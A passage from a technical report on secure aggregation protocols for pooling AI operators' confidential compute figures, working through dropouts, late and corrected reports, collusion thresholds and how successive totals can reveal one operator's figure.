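If E leaves before sharing its keys, A to D notice that they have no shares from E and calculate their masks without it. Their masked figures are then 7,178, 2,797, 907 and 4,264, which add up to 15,146. In the last round they reveal shares of one another's self-mask seeds. The four self-masks add up to 23,961, so the aggregator gets

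15,146 − 23,961 = −8,815 ≡ 1,185.

If E leaves after sharing its keys but before sending its figure, the others have already included their masks with E. The aggregator receives the first four masked figures in the table, which add up to 10,193. A to D reveal shares of their own four self-mask seeds and of E's exponent. The aggregator rebuilds all five secrets and gets

10,193 − 23,961 − 25,047 = −38,815 ≡ 1,185.

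If E's 6,292 arrives after that, its self-mask still hides the 75.

If E leaves after sending its figure, it is on the list of counted operators. A to D reveal shares of all five self-mask seeds, and nobody reveals a share of an exponent. The five masked figures add up to 16,485 and the five self-masks to 25,225, so the total is

16,485 − 25,225 = −8,740 ≡ 1,260.

The total still includes E's report even though E has dropped out. As with threshold sharing of the reports themselves, an operator can't withdraw its figure by no longer responding.

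In all three cases, t = 4 means that A, B, C and D must all answer in the last round. If D also left, the aggregator would hold only three shares of each secret and could not recover the total.

### Making sure everyone has the same list

The rule against revealing both secrets assumes that all operators are looking at the same list. A dishonest aggregator could send them different ones.

Suppose the operators had chosen t = 3, and the aggregator wanted to know what D and E reported together. It could send each operator a list with three counted names, which is long enough not to arouse suspicion:

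| Operator | Counted on its list | Missing from its list |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, D, E | B, C |
| B | B, D, E | A, C |
| C | C, D, E | A, B |
| D | C, D, E | A, B |
| E | B, D, E | A, C |

Without round 4, each operator would reveal its shares of the exponents of the two operators missing from its list. The aggregator would get at least three shares of each exponent belonging to A, B and C, enough to rebuild all three exponents and remove every mask that connects A, B and C to D and E. All five operators would also reveal their shares of the self-mask seeds of D and E. The aggregator would learn that D and E reported 193 between them, while every operator believed that the total included three reports.

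The signatures prevent this because an operator reveals nothing until it has seen t signatures on the same list it signed, and no list in the table could get more than two signatures.

Colluding operators can weaken the check by signing more than one list. If c operators collude, they can sign two different lists, while each of the other n − c signs only one. That makes n + c signatures, and the aggregator needs 2t to get both lists approved. It therefore fails if

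2t > n + c,

which is the condition in Bonawitz and colleagues' security proof. Five operators with t = 4 are safe against an aggregator with up to two accomplices, because 8 is more than 7. With t = 3, a single accomplice is enough. The aggregator could get one list with E and another without E approved, then rebuild both of E's secrets.

The proof covers privacy but not the accuracy of the total. An operator can still spoil the total by handing out false shares or returning altered ones. The aggregator can catch a false exponent by checking it against the operator's public number. A self-mask seed has no public counterpart, so the aggregator couldn't tell a total made wrong by a false seed from a correct one. Bonawitz and colleagues leave detecting such sabotage to future work and warn that finding the culprit often takes several more rounds. Sabotage is probably easier to deal with among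 a few companies with enforceable contracts than among a million anonymous phones.

### Why dropouts were slow to repair in 2017

In the original measurements, dropouts slowed the server considerably. Bonawitz and colleagues simulated 500 phones that each sent a list of 100,000 numbers. The server took 2.0 seconds to produce the total when no phones dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. With 1,000 phones and 30% dropouts, it took almost seven minutes. The simulations tested the worst case, in which phones dropped out after sharing their keys but before sending their lists.

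Almost all of that time went into mask expansion, which turns a short seed into a mask as long as the list. If d of n participants are missing, the server has to expand one self-mask for each counted participant and one pairwise mask for each pair of a counted and a missing participant:

(n − d) + d(n − d).

With no dropouts, 500 phones require 500 mask expansions. With 150 dropouts, they require 350 + 52,500 = 52,850, about 106 times as many. The unmasking round took 113 times as long, so mask expansion explains nearly the whole slowdown.

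Recovering the total would take very little computation with AI operators. If three out of ten dropped out, the aggregator would have to expand 28 single-number masks, made up of one for each of the seven remaining operators and 21 that they shared with the three dropouts. The 500-phone test required more than five billion numbers.

The messages are also short. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, each operator sends or receives 2n public numbers and 5n − 4 shares, where n is the number of operators. At 32 bytes each, that is 2,112 bytes per operator when there are ten operators and 992 bytes when there are five. The masked figure adds eight bytes.

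Rajabi and Toorani (2026) tested close to this number of participants in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*. They simulated ten hospitals, eight of which trained a model together in each run while the other two tested it. Each update had about 60,000 numbers. With Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, each sum took about 0.05 seconds of computation for the server and about 0.02 seconds for each hospital. The test included no deliberate dropouts, but a compute report with 30 entries would be 2,000 times shorter than one of these updates.

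For companies, the main burden is likely to be staff time. Every operator has to send a message in each of five rounds, and at some companies a lawyer may want to approve each one.

### Simpler repairs for a few operators

For a compute report, sharing keys instead of data saves little or nothing. The two secrets take 64 bytes per recipient, however long the report is. At eight bytes per entry, a share of the report itself is smaller than that for up to seven entries, and is still only 240 bytes for 30 entries.

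Operators could therefore go back to threshold sharing of the reports themselves, as described earlier. That takes only three steps (send shares, agree on the list, send subtotals) and requires no masks. But any t operators can rebuild a competitor's report on their own. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, the operators by themselves learn nothing about one another's reports, whatever t is, because only the aggregator has the masked figures. Companies that fear their rivals more than the regulator have good reason to prefer that protocol.

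Another option is to use plain pairwise masks and restart without E if E drops out. The remaining operators need fresh masks, but five companies could set these up in a day. As with additive shares, another dropout can block the restart, and if E's old message arrives late, it can expose E's report.

An older protocol by Ács and Castelluccia, which Bonawitz and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, uses self-masks without any shares. After the aggregator has announced who is missing, each remaining operator replies with one number, its self-mask plus its masks with the missing operators. If E never sends its figure, A replies with 2,503 + 3,871 = 6,374, B with 7,125, C with 8,638 and D with 6,871. These add up to 29,008, and

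10,193 − 29,008 = −18,815 ≡ 1,185.

Each operator sends two numbers per quarter, and E's self-mask protects its report if its figure arrives late. But the total can't be recovered if any operator whose figure has arrived fails to send the second number. Asking again with a longer list of missing operators can expose the self-masks, and then the reports, of those that have already replied. This method suits operators that rarely drop out between messages.

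### Sharing the mask instead of the report

*LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) removes the pairwise masks. Each participant hides its figure under a single mask and gives the others threshold shares of that mask. After the figures have arrived, participants each add up the shares they hold for everyone on the counted list. The server uses these subtotals to find the sum of the masks without learning any individual mask.

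So and colleagues illustrate this with three users, any two of whom can recover the total. In their example, each user has a mask z and draws another random number, n. It keeps or sends these shares:

- −z + n for the first user;
- 2z + n for the second user;
- z + n for the third user.

Suppose A, B and C do this modulo 10,007, and A drops out before sending its figure. B's mask is 6,420 and its other random number is 3,915. C's mask is 2,208 and its other random number is 8,713. B's masked figure is 365 + 6,420 = 6,785 and C's is 290 + 2,208 = 2,498. These add up to 9,283.

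B now adds up its two shares of the form 2z + n and gets 29,884 ≡ 9,870. C adds up its two shares of the form z + n and gets 21,256 ≡ 1,242. The difference is

9,870 − 1,242 = 8,628,

which is the sum of the two masks. Subtracting it from 9,283 leaves 655, the correct total for B and C.

The server only has to compute one combined mask, however many participants are missing. In tests with up to 200 users, the aggregation ran about 13 times as fast as with Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol. The speed doesn't matter for ten compute reports, but the protocol is also usefully simpler, because each operator has one secret instead of two. The operators can exchange the shares weeks before the quarter ends, because the masks don't depend on the reports. A late figure stays hidden because nobody reveals its mask separately. Rival operators can't read one another's reports without the aggregator,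 since they hold shares of the masks and not of the figures.

So and colleagues assume the server follows the protocol. AI operators would need to add a signed list and refuse to send a second subtotal for the same masks. With those additions, their method is probably the simplest repair that handles a dropout at any stage and protects operators from their rivals.

### Fewer partners and reusable keys

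Other successors reduce overhead that matters mainly for large groups. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the variant mentioned earlier, in which each participant shares masks and keys with only a few random partners. The number of partners grows very slowly as more participants join. However, recovery from dropouts is very likely rather than certain, because too many of one participant's partners may be missing at once.

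Rajabi and Toorani measured how much time this saves. With 70 simulated hospitals and 11 partners each, the server needed 0.4 seconds per sum instead of 8. With ten hospitals and five partners each, the saving was less than 0.03 seconds, so ten AI operators would give up certainty for almost no gain in speed.

In *Flamingo*, the system with reusable secrets mentioned earlier, a small committee of participants handles dropouts by helping the server remove the masks for one sum at a time. This doesn't reveal the long-term secrets behind the masks, so it doesn't expose earlier quarters as a rebuilt exponent would. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) object in *Willow* that *Flamingo* requires a register of every participant's keys, has to fix the participants of each sum in advance, and needs a large fraction of them online at the right time. These requirements are hard to meet with phones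 but easy for a known group of companies with a reporting deadline.

### Reporting with a single message

In *Willow*, each participant sends only one message and never has to return. Before any reports arrive, a committee of "decryptors" publishes an encryption key. Each participant encrypts its figures with a fresh key of its own, encrypts that key with the committee's key, and sends both results to the server.

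The encryption allows addition, so the server can add up the encrypted figures to get the encrypted total, and separately add up the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the sum of the keys, which unlocks only the total. A participant that sends nothing isn't in either sum, so there are no masks to remove when it drops out.

Adding up encrypted keys allows an attack. Suppose E colludes with the server and sees the encrypted keys of A, B and C before sending its own. E can then send the negative of their sum, even though it doesn't know any of the keys. When D's key is added, the other keys cancel, and the committee unknowingly decrypts D's key. *Willow* therefore requires every participant to prove that it knows the key it has encrypted. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) show that the original security argument has a gap, because these proofs need a stronger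 property than *Willow* had assumed. They must also prevent an attacker from adapting other participants' proofs.

The operators use two layers of encryption to save the committee work. Without the fresh keys, the committee would have to decrypt the sum of the figures directly, and its work would grow with the length of the list. That would be acceptable for a compute report of up to a few dozen entries, so the operators could leave out one layer.

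The operators would still have to trust the committee. *Willow* assumes that more than half of the committee's members are honest, and someone other than the server has to check that the server hasn't asked the committee to decrypt a single participant's key. Operators that can find such independent bodies could instead send them additive shares, which need much simpler arithmetic. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also lets each participant send data only once per sum. *DisAgg* comes closer to using independent collectors, because a small committee of participants does the adding itself.

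Phones are the main reason for this work. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has used two generations of secure aggregation on a large scale, but that the need to keep phones online for several rounds has limited its use. In May 2026 the company introduced a one-message protocol, which it is using to measure how well Android's safety features work. AI operators have permanent staff and internet connections, so they have much less to gain from sending only one message.

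### Limits that apply to every protocol

Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, prove that a protocol that handles dropouts needs an unmasking round even when every operator reports, if secrecy must hold against unlimited computing power and late messages may still reach the server.

The reason is the conflict Shi and colleagues had pointed out. If the five masked figures alone revealed the total of 1,260, a late figure from E would give the aggregator both that total and the 1,185 for A to D, and it could subtract to find E's figure. The operators must therefore keep some secret back until they have agreed whose figures count, then send another message to reveal it. In one-message protocols such as *Willow*, the committee handles this step.

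Zhao and Sun found that the participants who answer in the unmasking round must outnumber the possible colluders. Zhu and colleagues show that this requirement stays the same no matter how many figures failed to arrive in the previous round.

An operator that misses the deadline for its figure can still help with the unmasking if the protocol allows it. In Zhu and colleagues' example with five users, the third and fourth fail to send their figures in time, but both may take part in the next round. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol accepts replies only from operators on the counted list. With five operators and t = 4, if E missed the deadline and D then disappeared, replies from A, B, C and E would still be enough to recover the total under Zhu and colleagues' rule, but not under Bonawitz and colleagues'.

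In the example, replies also get shorter as more users answer. For a list of six numbers, each user sends two numbers if all five reply, three if four reply, and six if only three do. The total is 10, 12 or 18 numbers, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same secrecy can use fewer. Operators with short reports can ignore this saving and always send the full six.

A treaty might add another layer, in which national authorities collect their own operators' masked reports and pass the sums to an international body. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion Resilience*, study such networks, where the authorities in the middle must learn nothing about the reports. They find that here, too, the remaining operators must outnumber the possible colluders.

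This condition can be hard to meet, because losing one authority means losing every operator behind it. For example, three countries might have four operators each. If the system must survive losing one country's authority and one operator in each of the other two countries, it can count on only six of the twelve operators, so it can protect the reports against at most five colluders.

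## Late and corrected reports

A late report is a harder problem than a missing one because the aggregator has already released a total without it. Suppose E misses the first quarter's deadline and the aggregator releases the total for A to D, 1,185. Three weeks later, E's report arrives and the aggregator replaces the total with 1,260. Anyone who has seen both totals can subtract one from the other to learn that E reported 75.

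Better cryptography can't prevent this, because a trusted clerk who announced the same two totals would also reveal the 75. The self-mask protects a slow message within one round but can't hide the difference between two correct totals. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) describes the same problem in an engineering department with one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of all the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can work out hers.

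### Other ways to get two totals

A correction has a similar effect. If A corrects its report from 412 to 430 and the aggregator changes the total from 1,260 to 1,278, a reader can tell that somebody's report rose by 18 units. That is usually harmless, but some mistakes are easy to guess. Suppose E entered 750 instead of 75, and correcting it lowers the total from 1,935 to 1,260. A reader who suspects that somebody typed an extra zero can divide the difference of 675 by nine to get the correct figure, 75.

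Two aggregators can expose a report even if neither makes a mistake. A national regulator might close its count on Friday and a treaty body on Monday. If E reports on Saturday, the regulator's total is 1,185 and the treaty body's is 1,260, so anyone who sees both can subtract them to get E's figure, 75. The aggregators should therefore agree on which reports to count, or share one total.

Restarting a round is also dangerous once the aggregator has the first total. Suppose it obtains 1,260, says its server crashed and asks everyone to start again, but D is unavailable the second time. The new total is 1,142, and the difference, 118, is D's report. A dishonest aggregator could invent the crash. Operators should treat a total as released once they send the last message needed to compute it, and refuse to rerun that quarter's round with a different counted set.

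Replacing the total with a yes-or-no answer reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a system that reveals only whether a count has reached a threshold. If the data change between two identical questions, comparing the answers shows whether the change moved the count across the threshold. The paper calls this an inherent consequence of giving exact answers about changing data, and says it would also affect systems like *Prio*. If a treaty capped the sector at 1,200 units a quarter, the aggregator might learn only that the combined total for A to D was under the cap and the total for all five was over it, but it could then infer that E's report had pushed the total over.

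### Subtracting one quarter from another

An aggregator that releases only one total per quarter can still reveal information about an operator, because an operator's figures are often similar from quarter to quarter. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in federated learning, where many devices train a model together by sending a server updates computed from their own data.

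Their simplest case also works for compute reports. Suppose A, B and C have the same figures to report in three consecutive quarters, 412, 365 and 290 respectively, but a different operator is missing each quarter. The totals are 777 without C, 655 without A and 702 without B. These add up to 2,134, which counts every operator twice, so the full total is 1,067. Subtracting each quarter's total from 1,067 gives the missing operator's figure.

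A proof by So, Güler and colleagues shows that this works for larger groups too. If the server picks a random subset of participants in each round and the updates stay the same, it can very probably work out every individual update after about as many rounds as there are participants. The proof assumes that the subsets are neither nearly empty nor nearly the whole group. In a simulation with 40 users, the server picked eight per round. Once training had settled down, 40 rounds of totals were enough to estimate each user's update with a typical error of about 4%.

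AI operators are much less exposed than this. They rarely miss a report, so the counted set usually stays the same, and repeated totals for the same set don't help to separate its members. Their figures also change more than the updates of a model that has almost finished training. Suppose the second quarter looks like this:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 455 |
| B | 365 | 340 |
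| C | 290 | 395 |
| D | 118 | 126 |
| E | 75 | 84 |
| Total | 1,260 | 1,400 |

If E was missing in the first quarter, subtracting the first total, 1,185, from the second, 1,400, gives 215. That is a poor estimate of E's 84 because it includes the other four operators' growth. If A was missing instead, the first total would be 848 and the difference 552, only 21% more than A's 455. Changes elsewhere in the sector make a small operator's figure much harder to estimate than a large one's.

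Outside information improves the estimate of E's share. An analyst might conclude from chip shipments and electricity use that A to D together performed between 1,300 and 1,330 units of computation in the second quarter. Subtracting that range from the total of 1,400 puts E's share between 70 and 100.

Security proofs for repeated rounds don't rule out such estimates. *Quantum ring all-reduce* (2026), which proposes a quantum protocol for adding up updates, proves that colluders who watch many rounds learn nothing they couldn't work out from their own inputs and the series of totals. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* has a similar guarantee, and both guarantees hold even if the totals reveal a report.

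### Waiting or closing the books

The operators need a rule for late reports before the first one occurs. Suppose E is three weeks late in the first quarter and on time in the second. The main options give these totals:

| Rule | First quarter | Second quarter | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for E | 1,260, three weeks late | 1,400 | 2,660 |
| Close without E | 1,185 | 1,400 | 2,585 |
| Carry E's figure forward | 1,185 | 1,475 | 2,660 |
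| Leave out D as well, then revise | 1,067, later 1,260 | 1,400 | 2,660 |
| Repeat E's previous figure of 70 | 1,255 | 1,400 | 2,655 |

Waiting for late reports is the safest option for privacy, because each quarter has only one total and it always covers the same operators. But any operator can delay the total for as long as it likes. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to quarterly statistics, but it could matter to a treaty body that suspects a violation. The rule also needs a deadline, and another rule for what happens after the deadline passes.

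If the aggregator stops accepting reports at the deadline, it can publish the total on time, but E's 75 units are never counted and the annual figure is too low. The aggregator must also refuse the late report permanently, even if including it would improve the total. Under this rule, an outsider can estimate E's second quarter at 70 to 100 units.

If the treaty caps the sector at 1,200 units a quarter, closing without E also rewards late reporting, because the published total of 1,185 is under the cap while the true total of 1,260 is over it. A fine for late reporting would have to outweigh that advantage.

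### Carrying the figure into the next quarter

E can instead add its late 75 to the 84 it reports for the second quarter and send 159. This needs no special cryptography, and the sum of the two quarterly totals is correct. But the first total is 75 too low and the second is 75 too high, so a limit on compute should cover a full year if operators may carry figures forward.

This also makes E slightly easier to estimate than leaving the figure out. The analyst who estimates A to D's total at 1,300 to 1,330 units can subtract that range from 1,475 to find that E's two reports add up to between 145 and 175, or about 73 to 88 per quarter. The range for E's total is still 30 units wide, but it covers two quarters, so the range for the quarterly average is only 15 units wide.

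The operators' own checks have to allow for the larger total when a report covers two quarters. Software that compares this total with what the chips could have done at full speed in one quarter would flag any operator whose utilization averaged more than 50% over the two quarters.

Carrying works better for corrections, because only the operator has to know about them. If A reported 412 instead of 430, it can add 18 to its second-quarter figure and send 473. The total becomes 1,418, and no outsider can tell the correction from ordinary growth.

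A large downward correction can make a report negative. Suppose E entered 750 in the first quarter and has to take back 675. Its second-quarter report is 84 − 675 = −591, which is 9,409 modulo 10,000. Adding the other four reports gives

1,316 + 9,409 = 10,725 ≡ 725 (mod 10,000).

Adding this to the mistaken first total of 1,935 gives 2,660, the correct total for the two quarters. *LightSecAgg* also represents negative numbers as values near the top of the range. But 9,409 would fail a proof that every report lies between 0 and 1,999, so the operators would have to design such proofs to accept corrections.

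It would be a mistake to put amounts carried from late reports in a separate entry. The second quarter's total would stay at 1,400, but the separate entry would reveal E's 75, because everyone knows that E was late. A separate entry is reasonable for corrections if nobody knows who made them.

### Revising for several operators at once

Another option is to revise a total only when the reports of several operators change together. Güler and colleagues divide the participants into fixed groups whose members must either all take part in a round or all stay out. Combining totals then cannot separate one member's contribution from those of the rest of its group. They prove that any way of choosing participants that meets their privacy guarantee must have this structure.

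The five operators could form one group of A, B and C and another of D and E. When E is late, the aggregator leaves out D too and releases a total of 1,067. After E reports, the aggregator releases the full total of 1,260. The difference is 193, the sum of D's and E's reports.

The first total leaves out a report that arrived on time. If D and E are each late one quarter in twenty, independently of each other, their group will miss almost one deadline in ten. D can also subtract its own 118 from the group's total of 193 to find E's 75. Each group needs at least three operators to prevent one member from working out another's report this way. Five operators can't form two groups of three, so they would all have to be in one group, which means waiting for everyone.

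Larger sectors have more room to form groups. Güler and colleagues simulated 120 users and a server that aimed to select 12 per round. With groups of three, the image classifier was 64.8% accurate, compared with 64.6% when the server selected users at random. With fixed groups of 12, accuracy fell to 55.7% because the server had to skip the many rounds when no complete group was available.

Counting how many reports have changed is not enough to protect a late one. Suppose E reports late, and the aggregator waits until D has corrected its 118 to 120 before replacing the total of 1,185 with 1,262. Two reports have changed, but the totals differ by 77, which is only 2 more than E's report. The aggregator should wait to add a late report until it can add other late reports of similar size at the same time, but with five operators there may never be any.

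A simple program can catch the most obvious mistakes before a release. Denning and Schlorer describe an "audit expert" by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that records each released sum as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each contributor included. The total of 1,185 has the row 1 1 1 1 0, and the proposed new total has the row 1 1 1 1 1. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 0 0 0 0 1, which isolates the fifth operator's report, so the program rejects the new total. Every operator could run this check if it knew the counted sets. But the check doesn't detect close estimates, and it assumes that the reports don't change.

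Rounding hides small corrections from readers of the published totals. Rounded to the nearest 100, 1,260 and 1,278 both become 1,300, so A's correction disappears. But 1,185 and 1,260 become 1,200 and 1,300, so readers can still tell that the late report was between 0 and 200. Rounding hides nothing from an aggregator that sees the exact totals before rounding.

### Using an old figure or an estimate

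Using an operator's earlier report in place of a missing one can keep the total roughly right. Suppose E reported 70 in the quarter before the first one. Collectors that still have the shares of that report can add them in again and release 1,255, without learning that E's figure was 70. This needs no help from E, but the collectors have to keep old shares, and they must not also release the total without E.

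If they later replace 1,255 with 1,260, they reveal that E's compute rose by 5 units. They could keep the stand-in permanently, but an operator that had doubled its compute might then report late on purpose so that its old figure would be counted.

A zero gives the same total as leaving E out, but E can send the zero itself, through the usual protocol, if it knows that its books won't be ready. A protected zero looks like any other report, so nobody can tell which operator was late, and the aggregator can't tell that the total of 1,185 is incomplete.

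E can do better by sending an estimate. If it estimates 70, the first-quarter total is 1,255. E then adds the missing 5 to its second-quarter report and sends 89, which makes that quarter's total 1,405. The two quarters add up to 2,660, and outsiders never learn that E was late. Each report could include an extra entry, with a 1 for an estimate and a 0 for a final figure. From the sum of these entries, the aggregator would learn how many figures were estimates, but not which operators sent them.

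This is probably the best rule for an operator that is still checking its logs. It doesn't help if the operator is unreachable or refuses to report, and the aggregator still has to choose between waiting and finalizing the total.

### Which methods can accept a late message

Collectors can accept late shares most easily, because additive shares from different quarters still add up correctly. Until the collectors release their subtotals, they can keep the quarter open and add E's shares when they arrive.

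In the May 2026 draft of Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol for two servers, the server that coordinates the work, called the leader, should wait if a batch has fewer reports than the agreed minimum, although it may eventually give up. Once the recipient has obtained the total, both servers must refuse any further report for that batch. The servers store each report's random ID so that they can't count the report twice. Earlier drafts allowed the recipient to collect a batch more than once, but the eleventh draft removed this option.

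In one mode of the protocol, a report's timestamp determines its batch, so if E's first-quarter report arrives too late, its figure is lost unless E includes it in a new report. In the other mode, the leader decides which reports to put together, so it could add E's late report to the second quarter's five and produce the total of 1,475 without E doing anything more. The recipient also learns the number of reports, so if it received a count of six from five operators, it could tell that one report was left over.

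Pairwise masks are less flexible. If the masks change every quarter, E's first-quarter masks don't cancel the masks that the others use in the second. In the earlier example with plain pairwise masks, E's late message was 5,028. Suppose the second-quarter reports of A to D add up to 1,316 and their new masks with E add up to 14,318. The aggregator gets

1,316 + 14,318 + 5,028 = 20,662 ≡ 662 (mod 10,000)

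instead of 1,316 + 75 = 1,391. As So and colleagues point out in *LightSecAgg*, the participants can't solve this by choosing matching masks in advance, because nobody knows who will be late. E has to put its old figure into a new report with the new masks.

Some methods with reusable keys have even more trouble with a changing group. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a method in which participants keep their keys for many rounds, and a committee helps the server only once in that time, by giving it the sum of the keys. The paper notes that this requires a fixed set of participants. If E were absent and the committee gave the server a second sum without E's key, the server could subtract one sum from the other to get E's key and decrypt E's earlier reports. The operators would therefore need new keys whenever one of them was missing.

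### Adding masks from different quarters

An asynchronous version of *LightSecAgg*, also described by So and colleagues, can combine messages from different rounds. Participants label the shares of their masks with the round. When the server has enough masked figures, it announces which participants and rounds they come from, so that everyone adds up the matching shares. The rest of the method stays the same.

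Suppose C's first-quarter report reaches the aggregator during the second quarter. The operators use the same sharing rule as before, modulo 10,007, and have these numbers:

| | Report | Mask (z) | Other random number (n) | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, second quarter | 455 | 1,350 | 7,024 | 1,805 |
| B, second quarter | 340 | 5,112 | 903 | 5,452 |
| C, second quarter | 395 | 4,306 | 2,771 | 4,701 |
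| C, first quarter | 290 | 2,208 | 8,713 | 2,498 |

B holds a share of the form 2z + n for each mask, and C holds one of the form z + n. B's four shares add up to 45,363 ≡ 5,335, and C's to 32,387 ≡ 2,366. The difference, 2,969, is the sum of the four masks modulo 10,007. Subtracting it from the sum of the masked figures gives

14,456 − 2,969 = 11,487 ≡ 1,480 (mod 10,007),

which is the second-quarter total of 1,190 for the three operators plus C's late 290.

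The operators have to keep their shares of an unused mask until the late figure arrives, and they must never use the same mask in two sums. If one total already included C's first-quarter figure, adding that figure to a second total could expose it.

In model training, the server usually gives an old update less weight because the model has changed since the update was computed. In a test by So and colleagues with 100 simulated users whose updates were up to ten rounds late, their method gave almost the same accuracy as a similar system that didn't protect the updates. A compute report must always have a weight of 1, because a report of 290 units should add 290 to the total however late it arrives.

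The asynchronous version helps phones because the server can use whatever arrives without asking for it again. A company can instead add the old figure to its next report, which works with any of the methods and gives the same total. The asynchronous version also doesn't prevent anyone from subtracting one total from another.

### Companies don't disappear like phones

Most of this research assumes that participants drop out by chance. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for phones with only sporadic access to power and the internet, so the server can't predict which ones will take part. Which phones are missing matters little, as long as enough take part.

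A sector total needs a report from every operator. The regulator knows who each operator is, and each probably has a legal duty to report. If E is late, the regulator can call, extend the deadline or impose a fine. Late reports should therefore be much rarer, but more likely to be deliberate. An operator might, for example, skip a quarter to keep a large training run out of the total.

Reporting after publication can also give an operator an advantage. If the aggregator has announced a total of 1,185 under a cap of 1,200, E knows that 15 units are left and might report 15 instead of its true figure of 75. A rule that allows late figures should require E either to commit to its number before the first total comes out or to accept an inspection of its logs afterwards.

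The list of missing operators can itself be sensitive. In the model that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the server tells all participants who failed to send a figure by the deadline. This list is only a set of meaningless identifiers when the participants are phones, but if they are five companies, A to D learn that E missed its deadline, which might suggest an outage, a legal dispute or a change of ownership. With collectors, only they need to know who is missing, and they can keep E's name from its competitors.

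## How few operators are enough

If only D and E report and the aggregator publishes their total of 193, D can subtract its own 118 and learn that E reported 75. E can work out D's report the same way, and no protocol can prevent this.

With three operators, one that subtracts its own report from the total learns only the sum of the other two. Abbe and colleagues, whose protocol shows the total to every participant, call three banks the simplest non-trivial case.

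Two operators can be enough if only the regulator sees the total. It learns that the total is 193 but not how much each operator reported, and neither operator learns anything about the other. This protection is fragile. If D tells the regulator its figure, the regulator can work out E's, and if the total leaks, each operator can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

If c operators pool their figures and know the total, they can subtract everything they reported themselves. The remainder must cover at least two other operators, or it would reveal one operator's figure, so the minimum is c + 2. If the total is published and no operators collude, c is 1, because each operator can still subtract its own figure, and the minimum is three. If only the aggregator sees the total, c is the number of operators that help it, which may be zero.

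Two honest operators are the bare minimum. If A, B and C collude, they can still tell that neither D nor E reported more than 193 units. Each additional honest operator makes such a limit less informative.

### What each dropout costs

The minimum rises if the total has to survive dropouts. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, which removes the masks of missing operators, at least t operators must answer in the last round. A group of n operators that wants to survive d dropouts should therefore choose

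t = n − d.

With a higher t, the group couldn't compute the total after d dropouts, while a lower t would weaken privacy to allow for more dropouts than the group expects.

A dishonest aggregator must also be unable to get two different lists of counted operators approved, which requires 2t > n + c. Substituting n − d for t gives 2n − 2d > n + c, so

n ≥ 2d + c + 1.

In addition, the total must cover at least two honest operators. A list needs at least t names, but c of them may be the aggregator's accomplices, so the protocol guarantees only t − c honest reports. The aggregator doesn't have to wait for real dropouts to get down to that number. It can pretend that d reports never arrived, and it can choose which ones. Requiring t − c to be at least 2 gives

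n ≥ d + c + 2.

The group has to satisfy both conditions. Without dropouts, the minimum is c + 2, as before. With one dropout, both formulas give c + 3. With two or more, 2d + c + 1 is larger, so it is the minimum.

The table shows how many colluding operators a group can withstand. A dash means the group is too small for that many dropouts even if nobody colludes.

| Operators (n) | No dropouts | 1 dropout | 2 dropouts | 3 dropouts | 4 dropouts |
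|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Preparing for one dropout means withstanding one colluder fewer, and every further dropout costs two, because lowering t by 1 lowers 2t by 2.

Publishing the total rules out only the table entry for three operators and one dropout. In that case, the total might cover just two operators, and each could then work out the other's report.

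Groups this small should probably choose a high threshold. If it is too high and too many operators drop out, the aggregator gets no total and has to call the missing companies. That is less serious than setting it too low, which may let the aggregator read individual reports unnoticed if enough operators collude. Groups of up to six operators could reasonably use t = n − 1, and groups of seven to ten could use t = n − 2 if they expect dropouts.

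The simpler repairs, *LightSecAgg* and exchanging threshold shares of the reports themselves, have the same limit. Honest operators answer for only one list, but colluders can answer for two. If 2t ≤ n + c, the aggregator can collect enough answers to compute two totals and subtract one from the other.

### A simpler rule that is sometimes too strict

Bonawitz and colleagues also give a ready-made rule for an aggregator that colludes with some participants. It sets t to two-thirds of n, rounded down, plus 1. The protocol then tolerates a number of colluders equal to a third of n, rounded up, minus 1, and the same number of dropouts. For small groups, this works out as follows:

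| Operators | t | Dropouts | Colluders under the rule | Colluders under the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule gives the same answer as the two conditions for four, seven and ten operators, and is stricter for the rest. With three operators, it allows no colluders. But the protocol is still secure with one colluder if nobody drops out, because t is then 3, 2t = 6 is greater than n + c = 4, and the total covers two honest operators. Rounding makes little difference with a thousand phones, but a handful of companies should use the exact conditions.

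If the aggregator has no accomplices, Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold t to half of n, rounded down, plus 1. With ten operators, t is 6 and up to four can drop out. When n is even and at least 4, this threshold also withstands one colluding operator, because 2t = n + 2.

### When the aggregator follows the protocol

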